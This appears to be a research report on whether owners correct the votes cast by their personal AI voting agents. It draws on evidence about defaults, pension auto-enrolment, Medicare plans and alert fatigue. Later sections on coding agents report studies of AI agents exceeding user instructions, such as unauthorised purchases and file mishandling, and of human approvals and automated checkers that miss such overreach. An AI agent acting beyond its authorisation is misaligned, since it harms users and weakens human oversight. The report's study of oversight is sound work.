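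More than 100,000 holders with over 3% of the company's shares had enrolled by March 2026. If individuals still owned about 40% of the shares, roughly one in 13 of their shares was enrolled. Turnout may have risen by less than that, because some of these holders may have been voting already.

No count of overrides or opt-outs seems to be public. A useful count would separate participants who voted against the board from those who stepped in but voted with it, since the latter left the default vote unchanged. It would also need to account for who enrols. People who distrust the board are unlikely to sign up, so even a very low override rate might reflect real agreement.

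The board has an interest in many of the votes it makes recommendations on, such as the election of its own members. Investors who agree with the board can sign up to the programme once, but those who would rather support shareholders' proposals against the board have no matching option and have to vote at each meeting. The programme has drawn a lawsuit, and Davis Polk is encouraging other companies to set up similar programmes.

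ExxonMobil's board publishes its recommendations before the meeting, and they are the same for every shareholder. A shareholder with a standing instruction to vote with the board can therefore quickly check whether she needs to override it on a proposal she opposes. The owner of an AI agent has to look up her own agent's choice on each question.

### Shares that brokers vote

US brokers have long cast default votes for customers who send no voting instructions. Most investors hold their shares through a broker, which forwards the voting papers and asks for instructions. Under Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange, if the broker has received none by the tenth day before the meeting, it may vote the shares on routine matters. Brokers have traditionally voted with management.

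Until 2010, "routine" included elections in which the board's candidates had no opponents. Brokers could therefore help re-elect directors with the shares of customers who had sent no voting instructions. The exchange removed these elections from the routine list for meetings held from January 2010, and later that year Congress barred brokers from voting uninstructed shares on executive pay. Brokers can still vote these shares on the choice of auditor, which helps companies reach the minimum attendance for a valid meeting.

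After the restriction, a silent customer's shares went unvoted in board elections, where previously they would likely have been voted for management. The change doesn't seem to have led many of these customers to vote. Fifteen years later, individuals were still voting only about a quarter of their ExxonMobil shares, and Davis Polk describes similar turnout at other companies.

The override rate is probably well below that quarter. Many of the investors who send instructions agree with management, so a broker's default vote would have given the same result. The figure also counts shares rather than investors, so a few large holders can raise it even if most small ones never reply.

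### Ballots that many people do change

Swiss elections to the National Council, the lower house of parliament, are the clearest case of people editing a prepared vote in large numbers. Each party prints a list of its candidates. Voters can hand in a list unchanged, or they can cross out names, enter a candidate twice, or write in candidates from other parties. Roughly half of the ballots in recent elections have departed from a party's printed list.

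Changing a Swiss party list is easier than overruling an Australian ticket was. A Swiss voter can change a single name, while an Australian had to replace the whole ranking. The printed list shows the Swiss voter exactly what she will be voting for. She usually has the papers at home for weeks, and she may know some of the candidates or have received a leaflet from them.

The 50% figure also counts everyone who changed at least one name, so it can be much higher than the override rate for single votes. If half of voters each changed three names on a list of 30, they would alter half of the ballots but only 5% of the names across all ballots. By the same measure, an AI agent's owner who overrode one of 200 votes in a year would count as having changed the default that year.

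Some countries let voters choose a candidate on a party's list with a single mark. Voters who don't mark a candidate accept the party's order. About a quarter of Swedish voters mark one, and in Belgium it has usually been more than half. But marking a candidate doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the party's order, because many voters choose someone already at the top.

Liquid democracy is closer to voting through an AI agent, because the voter chooses who casts the default vote. A member can vote on a question herself or delegate her vote to another member. Under the usual design, a member who has delegated can still vote directly on any question, and her vote replaces the delegate's. Override rates from these systems would be very useful, but published figures usually show how many people delegate, not how often they later vote for themselves.

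Even a good count of overrides would need careful interpretation. If the delegate votes in the last hour, the member can't see the vote she might want to override. If she votes early because the subject interests her, she may never learn whether the delegate would have agreed. Only a direct vote that differs from the delegate's would show that she had corrected the delegate.

### Which system most resembles an AI agent

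The systems differ in who writes the default, how much work it takes to overrule, and whether the voter is already paying attention.

| System | Who writes the default | What an override takes | Voter already has a ballot in hand | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate tickets, 1984–2013 | Party | Numbering at least 90% of candidates | Yes | 3–15% of voters |
| Victorian tickets, 2018 and 2022 | Party | Five numbers | Yes | 7–9% of voters |
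| Swiss party lists | Party | Changing one name | Yes | About half of ballots, counting any change |
| Broker votes | Broker | Sending an instruction | No | At most about a quarter of individuals' shares |
| ExxonMobil's programme | Board | Voting at that meeting | No | No public count |
| Personal AI agent | Software using the owner's profile | Replacing one vote | No | 9% of Habermolt users revised an opinion |

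ExxonMobil's programme is the closest match to the agent in the running example. A participant sets it up once, it votes in her absence, and she can replace any vote without leaving the programme. But it usually covers only one meeting a year, so a yearly reminder may be enough, while the agent votes about four times a week. We also can't yet calculate the programme's override rate without a count of overrides.

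Victoria's 7–9% is the most useful figure because overriding the default took little effort, the results were binding, and most people had some idea that parties traded votes. The rate may be lower for people who first have to open a notice, since Victoria's voters were already filling in a ballot. An owner would also have fewer reasons to override an agent that follows her views closely than voters had to override a party's ticket.

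The Victorian figure is a share of people at one election, so it should not be applied directly to one voter's 200 votes in the running example. If she overrode 7% of her agent's votes and chose only wrong ones, she would correct 14 of the 20 wrong votes, far more than the 1.2 in the illustrative chain. But the figure could equally mean that 7% of owners check everything and the other 93% never correct a vote. An operator would have to publish overrides per owner, as well as the total, to distinguish these cases.

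In Victoria and Tasmania, everyone who voted for a party above the line got one of the same few rankings, so a newspaper or candidate could help voters by warning all of them at once. A personal AI agent's mistake may affect only its owner, so journalists and campaigns are unlikely to find it unless many agents have the same fault.

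## Why people leave a default in place

An override button only helps people who think about using it. Evidence from pensions and health insurance suggests that many people who keep a default have never compared it with the alternatives. In one large study, people were hardly more likely to act when the default suited them badly. Making overrides easier would therefore probably solve only part of the problem.

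### Four explanations

Suppose a voter's agent has voted against a security audit that she would have supported. She may leave the vote in place because changing it would mean reading the proposal, making up her mind and finding the right button, and she may reasonably decide the result isn't worth the effort. If effort is the reason, she should override the agent more often when more is at stake or when overriding takes fewer steps.

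People may also leave a default in place because they aren't paying attention or keep putting off the decision. Someone who has never thought about the vote can't weigh its pros and cons, so higher stakes may not change what she does. Postponement does more harm here than with most defaults because an override window may close within days, whereas a worker who puts off joining a pension plan can join next year.

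Even if she looks, she may take the agent's choice as advice, particularly if she thinks it understood the proposal better than she did. Or the recorded vote may become her reference point, so that she sees "no" as what she already has and "yes" as a change that could turn out badly. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people found a policy more attractive when researchers had arbitrarily labelled it the status quo.

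Researchers try to separate these explanations by varying one condition at a time. Another study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found that people follow a default less when they distrust whoever set it, so they were probably treating it as advice. Researchers have also tested time pressure. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments and found that defaults influenced people more when they decided quickly. When people took longer, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. An owner who glances at a notice for ten seconds resembles the hurried participants, even if the override window stays open for a week.

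### Automatic enrolment in pensions

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that stopped requiring employees to sign up for its pension plan and instead enrolled them unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea point out that the plan's economic features stayed the same, so employees had no new financial reason to join. Participation among new employees still more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

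The company also had to pick a contribution rate and an investment fund for the people it enrolled. Many of them kept both, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Keeping the default rate often meant missing part of the money their employer would have added if they had saved more. Madrian and Shea attribute employees' keeping the defaults partly to inertia and partly to reading them as investment advice.

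In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found similar results at other companies. Participation was above 85% at all three of the large firms they studied, and savers tended to stay at a low default savings rate.

Many employees who didn't sign up straight away were postponing rather than refusing. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* graphs enrolment among workers who had to sign themselves up. About 25% had joined after one month, 55% after two and 80% by 20 months. If the company had closed enrolment after a month, most of the eventual joiners would have seemed not to want a pension.

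### Drug plans assigned at random

People may keep a default because they like it or out of inattention. To separate these reasons, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied defaults assigned at random by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Medicare subsidises private prescription drug plans, and it assigned each person on a low income to one of the plans that were free to them. They could choose another before their cover began, or switch at the start of any later month.

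Only 16% of new members chose a plan for themselves before their cover began, and 55% still hadn't chosen one after five years. Being lucky in the draw can't explain most of this. Nearly everyone had at least five free plans to choose from, so no more than about one person in five would get their favourite by chance. Subtracting the 16% who chose for themselves leaves at least 64% who began in a plan they wouldn't have picked.

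Medicare members were not especially attached to the plan they had. When a plan's price rose above the subsidy, Medicare moved the members it had placed there to another plan, chosen at random, unless they objected. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared plans priced just below and just above the subsidy. Fewer than 1% of members changed plan when the default was to stay, but about 97% did when the default was to move, even though they could have kept their old plan for as little as $2 a month. Many more would have objected if they had strongly preferred their existing plan, whether because they were satisfied with it or because they treated it as a reference point.

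The lottery also gave some people much worse defaults than others. One plan might cover all the drugs a person already took, while another covered few of them. Members whom Medicare moved to the worst-fitting fifth of plans reduced their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for other members it moved. For people whose available plans differed most, the reduction reached nearly 30%. Yet fewer than 10% opted out, however badly the plan fitted, and members with the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose for themselves than members with the best-fitting ones.

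Effort alone explains these results poorly. About 92% of members would have had to find switching so burdensome that they would give up more than $1,040 to avoid it, while about 3% found it no burden at all. When Brot-Goldberg and colleagues followed people whose plans had closed, 26.5% chose for themselves on some occasions and not on others. If effort were the only cause, only about 4% should have done so, because a person's burden should stay much the same from year to year. Their model attributes about two thirds of the variation in attention to passing circumstances and one third to lasting differences between people.

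In the Medicare results, people were barely more attentive when they had more to lose. This is evidence against one possible defense of voting agents, that owners will save their attention for the questions they care about most. An owner may instead check whichever votes arrive when they have free time.

The result may not carry over in full to votes cast by AI agents. Comparing drug plans is harder than noticing that an agent voted "no" when one wanted "yes". Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also cite laboratory and survey experiments in which people were more attentive when the stakes rose, although the experimenters had already got those participants to look at the question. The study also doesn't rule out that some Medicare members took the default as advice, assuming that officials had picked a suitable plan for them.

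### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that each compared opt-in and opt-out arrangements. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the studies, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, conventionally considered medium-sized.

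The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, 10 showed no clear effect, and 2 showed an effect in the opposite direction. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold firmer views about the environment than about products. If that's right, owners should be more willing to override an agent's vote on a question of principle than on a routine fee change.

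Two trained raters also scored each study for how far its default seemed to work through effort, advice or a reference point. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like advice or the status quo. The effort score had no measurable relationship with the size of the effect, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. In real systems, that difficulty varies a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. In Australia, more voters overruled party tickets where they had to write only five numbers to do so.

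Averages like this one can be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this, and their method suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adding estimates for those studies raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. But they advise caution, because one of their tests is unreliable when results differ this much. The 27-point figure summarizes past studies, but it is a poor forecast for any particular new system.

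### Why the effect on savings is smaller

A default can change what people do on the first day without changing much in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine US firms introduced automatic saving with 55,937 hired in the year before. Some firms enrolled new employees automatically, some raised contributions each year unless employees opted out, and some did both.

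Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggests that automatic enrollment in workplace savings plans raises saving by 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues followed employees for longer and estimated an increase of 0.6%. Their estimate was lower because employees who were not automatically enrolled gradually caught up, many employees left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew an average of 42% of their balance in cash.

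Employees also rejected the automatic increases far more often than earlier work implied. Across 21 pension plans, only 43% of employees followed the default at the first increase, 36% at the second and 29% at the third. At plans run by the fund company Vanguard, about 60% accepted. An annual increase takes money out of pay on a known date, and Choi and colleagues think the dates may have been especially noticeable at the firms with the 21 plans.

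These figures show people rejecting a default that they notice and dislike, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that owners will control their agents. But an employee can reject all future increases with one decision, whereas an agent's owner has to override each wrong vote separately. In this report's terms, the employee's decision is closer to an opt-out than to an override.

The default's effect on pension saving fades slowly, but this has no real counterpart in voting. An employee who saved too little this year can save more later, so waiting does little harm. The economist Choukhmane argues that this is why an opt-out cost of only about $250 is enough to explain the inertia in pension saving, when earlier studies had put the cost in the thousands of dollars. A voter can't make up for a wrong vote after the count has closed, so only the default's initial effect matters.

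### The political levy in British unions

British trade unions have tested a default in politics for more than a century. A union that wants to spend money on political campaigns or donate to a party must keep a separate political fund, and each member may decide whether to contribute. Lord Burns, who had chaired a parliamentary committee on the subject, put the average contribution at just £4.84 a year in a 2016 debate (Hansard, *Trade Union Political Funds and Political Party Funding*), but in 2014, unions affiliated to the Labour Party raised £22 million this way and gave the party £10 million of it.

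Parliament has switched the default four times since 1913. The table combines figures from Hansard and the *Annual Report* (2026) of the Certification Officer, who regulates trade unions.

| Period | What happens if a member does nothing | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–1927 | Contributes | No figure given |
| 1927–1946 | Doesn't contribute | Fell by about a third |
| 1946–2018 | Contributes | Rose by about half; 89% in 2013 |
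| March 2018 to February 2026 | New members don't contribute | 67% of all members in the latest returns |
| Since February 18, 2026 | New members contribute | No figures yet |

Participation fell by a third and then rose by a half, which brought it back to where it started. This is the pattern we would expect if the default caused both changes, although Burns warned that the old data were unreliable. Northern Ireland kept the 1927 rule, and about 28% of members there were contributing in 2016. Its politics are different enough that the 61-point gap between 28% and 89% probably overstates the effect of the default alone.

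Applying the 1927 change to 2013 suggests that about 30 of every 89 contributing members would have stopped if they had needed to opt in. Those 30 weren't necessarily opposed to the levy. Burns thought large numbers of existing members were likely to ignore letters asking them to choose, and feared they would make no choice. Some members may not have known they had one. In the same debate, a former minister, Lord King, accused unions of breaking a promise to tell members about their right to opt out; the unions disputed this.

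The 67% figure comes from 19 unions, where 2,659,887 members contributed and 1,289,763 didn't. It isn't directly comparable with the 2013 figure, because the large union Unite hadn't filed a full return and many members had joined before the rule changed in 2018. Under the same law, the share of members who contributed ranged from 38% at Prospect to 89% at the bakers' union. Members' politics, how unions recruit, and the number of members who joined before 2018 could all help explain that range.

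The Employment Rights Act 2025 restored the older default for people who join from February 18, 2026. According to the government's guidance, *Trade union law*, existing members who weren't contributing stay out, whether or not they ever decided to. The Act also removed unions' duty to remind members of their right to opt out after each annual return. People who joined a union just before and just after that date are probably much alike, so comparing them would give a good measure of the default effect. The regulator publishes only totals for each union, so the unions would have to release figures by joining date.

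### When an override is worth the trouble

The effort explanation can be written as a formula. In the version that Brot-Goldberg and colleagues describe, a person gives up the default when her own choice would be worth more to her than the default by at least the cost of choosing. For a vote, the gain has two parts: the chance of changing the result, and the satisfaction of having voted as she believes. She overrides if

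p × V + E > C

where p is the chance that her override changes the result, V is what changing it is worth to her, E is the expressive value of voting rightly whatever the result, and C is the cost of checking and acting.

Suppose that losing the vote on the security audit would cost the voter $200, and that her override has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the result. She values her time at $12 an hour. Checking the vote takes four and a half minutes, or 90 cents, and overriding it takes another 30 seconds, or 10 cents. She overrides if

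0.0001 × $200 + E > $1.00

Her influence on the result is worth two cents. She needs an expressive value of more than 98 cents to make up the difference.

She has a much stronger reason to act on her pension than on the vote. Suppose spending an hour to raise her contribution would get her another $500 a year from her employer. She gets the money whatever anyone else decides, so p is 1. The gain is about 40 times the cost, whereas her influence on the vote is worth a fiftieth of the cost. Yet Madrian and Shea found that many employees left such money unclaimed.

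The calculation also assumes that she knew which vote to check. Her agent is right 90% of the time, so on average she has to check ten votes to find a wrong one. Each correction therefore costs $9.10, and checking all 200 votes would take 15 hours a year. That effort is a good reason not to look for wrong votes, but once she has found one, overriding it takes only ten cents' worth of time, so effort is a poor reason to leave it in place.

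A voter who cares about other people has more reason to act. If the wrong result would also cost each of 10,000 other members $200, and she gave their losses even 5% of the weight she gives her own, V would rise by $100,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing that loss is worth $10, enough to cover the whole search. Expressive value can also be large, since millions of people vote in elections that a single ballot will almost certainly not decide. But someone whose agent has already voted may feel that she has taken part, which would lower E.

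The formula shows when an override would be worth the trouble to someone who weighed the decision. It doesn't predict how often people will override, because the Medicare members mostly didn't weigh theirs. If attention depends little on the stakes, the small stakes of a single vote may reduce overrides by less than the formula implies, and raising the stakes would do little to increase overrides.

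### Having an agent and accepting its votes

A personal voting agent can involve two defaults. One determines whether a person has an agent if she does nothing, and the other determines what happens to each vote once she has one. Users of Habermolt and Event Horizon and the shareholders in ExxonMobil's programme signed themselves up, so only the default on individual votes applied to them. An organisation could instead give every member an agent and let members opt out.

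Few people seem to want an AI agent to make community decisions for them. The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like such decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. The participants came from an online recruitment service and 67% were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population.

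Automatic enrolment could create far more agents than an opt-in scheme. In an organisation with 1,000 members, if only the 3.7% opted in, there would be 37 agents. Adding the 27-point average from the meta-analysis would bring the total to about 310. If members behaved like the employees at the three firms with automatic pension enrolment, it would exceed 850. In either case, most of the agents would belong to people who would have preferred another arrangement.

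These are rough estimates. Someone whose first choice is an AI that helps her may still accept one that votes, especially if she can override it. The survey question didn't offer that combination. Members who distrust the organisation may not read its default as advice and may opt out in larger numbers than employees do. Still, an operator that enrolled people automatically couldn't treat the number of agents as evidence that members wanted them. The committee Burns chaired saw the same problem with the levy and recommended that new union members make an active choice when they join.

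Automatic enrolment would probably also lower the share of wrong votes that owners correct. People who set up an agent at least know that it exists, while members whom the organisation enrolled may not recognise its notices. Members who do notice and object can opt out once, which is easier than checking 200 votes a year. In the running example, opting out would prevent 20 wrong votes a year, but the voter would also lose the 180 that the agent gets right unless she then voted herself.

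## Whether people read the notices their agents send

Doctors, computer users and programmers receive many automated messages asking them to check something, and they dismiss or approve most of them without checking. No operator of voting agents seems to publish how many of its notices people open, so these groups provide the best evidence on whether people read such notices, which is the first step in correcting a vote. Their behaviour suggests that sending fewer notices helps less reliably than one might expect. Much depends on which votes the notices report and when they arrive.

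### Why people stop reading

Notification fatigue has at least three possible causes. Habituation means that a person responds less to something the more often she sees it, even if she knows it matters. Overload means that she gets more messages than she has time for. She may also have learned to distrust the messages because most earlier ones required no action from her.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. A voter who has got used to her agent's notices might read them again if they looked different, while a voter with too little time needs fewer of them. A voter who distrusts the notices will probably start reading again only when more of them report votes she would want to change.

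More accurate agents could make people even less likely to read the notices. If an agent casts 200 votes a year, sends a notice for each, and matches the voter's choice 90% of the time, 20 of those notices report a wrong vote. At 99%, only two do, so the voter has even less reason to look for them.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' vital signs, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led hospital staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases to switch them off.

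### Alerts about dangerous prescriptions

When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, hospital software often shows an alert. Medical researchers call dismissing this alert an "override". The term means nearly the opposite in voting, where a voter overrides an agent's vote by acting on a warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier results and found that prescribers dismissed 79.8% of these alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

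Clinicians are often right to dismiss alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Prescribers there still accepted only 40% of the rest, but the researchers examined 496 dismissals by the 62 prescribers who dismissed the most and judged 68.2% of those dismissals appropriate. Dismissing alerts may become automatic because it is usually the right decision. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians with this habit can miss true alerts.

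In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from habituation, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

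Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

If the 30% drop held with each added reminder, a clinician would accept the most reminders in total when she received about three per visit. With six, she would accept roughly as many as with one. This is only a rough guide, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and didn't run an experiment.

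In one study, clinicians showed no sign of tiring of a new reminder over the months, though the researchers could track only six new reminders and 46 clinicians. They also cite a study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### Warnings that look alike

Experiments with computer security warnings give clearer evidence of habituation. In one, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and rated how serious various warnings were. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell as the warnings reappeared. Participants also looked at fewer points on each warning, about 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Some of the response returned overnight.

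In a field experiment, 102 students chose and installed phone apps for three weeks. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for certain risky permissions, such as the ability to delete their photos. The students saw about five permission warnings each weekday. At first they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

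The voter's agent sends only about four notices a week, perhaps too few to cause much habituation on their own, but she also gets notifications from other apps on her phone. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019, *The Fog of Warnings*) found that people who had got used to an unimportant notification also paid less attention to a one-time security warning. The size of this effect depended on how similar the two looked, and tiredness didn't explain it. A vote notice that looks like a delivery update may therefore get little attention even the first time it appears.

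### Permission requests from coding agents

Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company Anthropic, writes and runs software. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That article also reports that 62% of users had either turned off all requests at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

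An approval rate of 97% could reflect careful reading if nearly all the requests are harmless. To test whether people were reading carefully, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace these requests, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But the test measures the share of known errors that people catch, which approval rates can't measure. It also suggests that repetition is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

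Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, which may be right, but the difference could also arise because a plan combines many steps. A user with a 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject 39% of 16-step plans without reading any step more carefully. For the same reason, a digest of 17 votes should prompt more corrections than a notice about one vote, even if the voter gives each vote no more attention.

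Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the request showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A notice that reads only "Your agent voted against Proposal 147" likewise doesn't explain what the proposal would do.

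### Neglect or supervision by exception

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

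Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, letting them work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is often called supervision by exception. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, stressing that these users don't intervene much more often.

The figures fit both readings. Someone who approves each step can object at that point and rarely needs to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat because people approve fewer steps by hand. Many interruptions also don't correct anything. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who found the agent unreliable may also have left long before their 750th session. The share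 of the agent's serious mistakes that experienced users caught would be better evidence.

Even if these programmers are supervising well, the voter would find it harder. A programmer often learns of a mistake because the program fails, but a wrong vote looks like a right one and causes no such failure. The voter can therefore supervise by exception only if something alerts her to the exceptions.

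### Whether fewer requests make people more careful

Cutting the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its instructions.

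Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the 7 unauthorised ones. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and passed only the other 10 to participants, including all 7 unauthorised ones. This group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, but approved 46% of the unauthorised actions. They may have trusted the assistant because a model was already checking it.

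A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests each. They approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. They were probably more careful than that figure suggests, because people who had banned a type of action never saw requests for it. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's results don't rule out a benefit from cutting hundreds of requests.

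Better information had a larger effect in another experiment. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent, half of which would break a restriction the user had set. Volunteers who saw a plain request approved 55% of the forbidden actions and took a median of 16 seconds to decide. Others saw the original restriction, the relevant history and a sentence on the combined effect of the agent's steps. They approved 24% but took 33 seconds, and they also turned down slightly more of the harmless requests.

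At those speeds, the voter would spend just under an hour a year reading 200 plain notices, or nearly two hours reading 200 fuller ones. The volunteers also had to answer each request before they could continue, whereas she can leave a notice unopened. Fuller notices are therefore easier to justify if she gets fewer of them.

### Separate notices, digests and ranked alerts

Suppose the voter's agent could report its 200 votes in one of three ways: a notice after every vote, a monthly digest of about 17 votes, or an alert about only the 10 votes most likely to be wrong. The reading rates below are assumptions, under which she is more likely to open a digest than a single notice, and most likely to open a rare alert.

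| What she receives | Assumed reading rate | Votes she reads about | Wrong votes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate notices | 30% | 60 | 6 |
| 12 monthly digests | 60% opened, half the entries read | 60 | 6 |
| 10 alerts about random votes | 80% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 10 ranked alerts, 5 about wrong votes | 80% | 8 | 4 |
| 10 ranked alerts, all about wrong votes | 80% | 8 | 8 |

She sees no more wrong votes in the digests than in the separate notices, because she skips half of their entries. If she read every entry in the digests she opened, she would see 12 wrong votes. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to act on any one reminder when several arrived together, which is a reason to doubt that she would read them all.

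Ranking saves a lot of reading. In the fourth row, half of the votes she reads about are wrong, compared with one in ten among the separate notices. But she sees two fewer wrong votes, because she gets no alert about the other 190 votes. She would see as many wrong votes with ranked alerts as with separate notices only if at least 7.5 of the 10 alerts were about wrong votes, or if fatigue cut her reading rate for separate notices to 20%.

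Hospital experience suggests that ranking alerts works only when the top alerts are ranked correctly. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% of them at the hospital where it didn't. Because the higher rate was exactly 100%, clinicians there may not have been able to refuse these alerts.

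Labeling an alert severe doesn't ensure that people act on it. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital dismissed 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. One combination of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts. When pharmacists reviewed dismissals, they recommended a different course of action in only 3.2% of cases.

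### When the agent ranks its own mistakes

The simplest way to rank votes is to ask the agent how sure it was of each. This should find the votes it was unsure about, but not those where it was confident and wrong. If a voter's profile wrongly records that she opposes all marketing budgets, her agent will be sure of every vote against one and will rank those votes last.

Suppose 8 of her 20 wrong votes come from errors like this, and the other 12 from questions where the agent was unsure. If she gets separate notices and reads 30% of them, she would see about 2.4 of the 8 errors. With ranked alerts she might see none, however carefully she read them. These 8 errors are also the most useful to find, because correcting one line in the profile could prevent several more wrong votes.

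The weekly email that Low and colleagues designed for Habermolt has the same weakness, because it ranks actions by checking them against the agent's own memory.

To make its checking model for Claude Code more independent, Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the checker did worse on a test set. Even without them, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

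Voting agents also go wrong by misjudging what their owners want, so a checker could easily make the same mistakes. A ranking would be more independent if it used evidence from outside the profile. For example, it could flag a vote where the agent disagreed with people who usually vote the way its owner does.

### How long the override window must stay open

A notice can lead to an override only if the voter reads it before the window closes. If she checks her notices every *d* days, and the window stays open for *w* days after a notice arrives, the share she sees in time is roughly

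share seen in time = *w* / *d*, up to a maximum of 100%

In an organisation that votes over seven days, an agent might vote at the end of the first day. If the service needs the last 24 hours to pass on the result, as Event Horizon's did, the voter has five days to override the agent. A voter who checks her notices once a week would see 5/7 of them in time, or about 71%. If the agent waits until two days before the deadline, she has one day to override it and would see about 14% in time.

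Monthly digests do much worse. With a five-day window, only about a sixth of the votes in a digest are still open when it arrives, so of the six wrong votes the voter reads about, she could still change one. Habermolt can rely on a weekly email because its discussions usually stay open. An organisation with firm deadlines needs a window at least as long as the usual gap between its members' visits, and its agents need to vote early enough to fit that window in before the deadline.

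A reminder the day before the deadline would help people who had put off a decision. But it would also repeat something voters had already seen, and clinicians were less likely to act on repeated messages.

The timing of a notice also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. Hospital software often has to interrupt because a prescription is about to go out, but a notice about a vote that stays open for five days can wait until the evening or whenever the voter has chosen to read her notices.

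## Whether people who check a vote notice that it is wrong

A voter who opens a notice in time still has to realise that her agent voted the wrong way. In the experiment closest to this task, researchers showed people altered copies of their own political answers. People corrected only 22% of the changes they discussed. It is also common for people to overrule a decision that was right. In one large US city, 90% of judges did worse when they overruled an algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone. An override can therefore make a vote worse, so the number of overrides doesn't measure how much good they do.

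### Missed problems and bad advice

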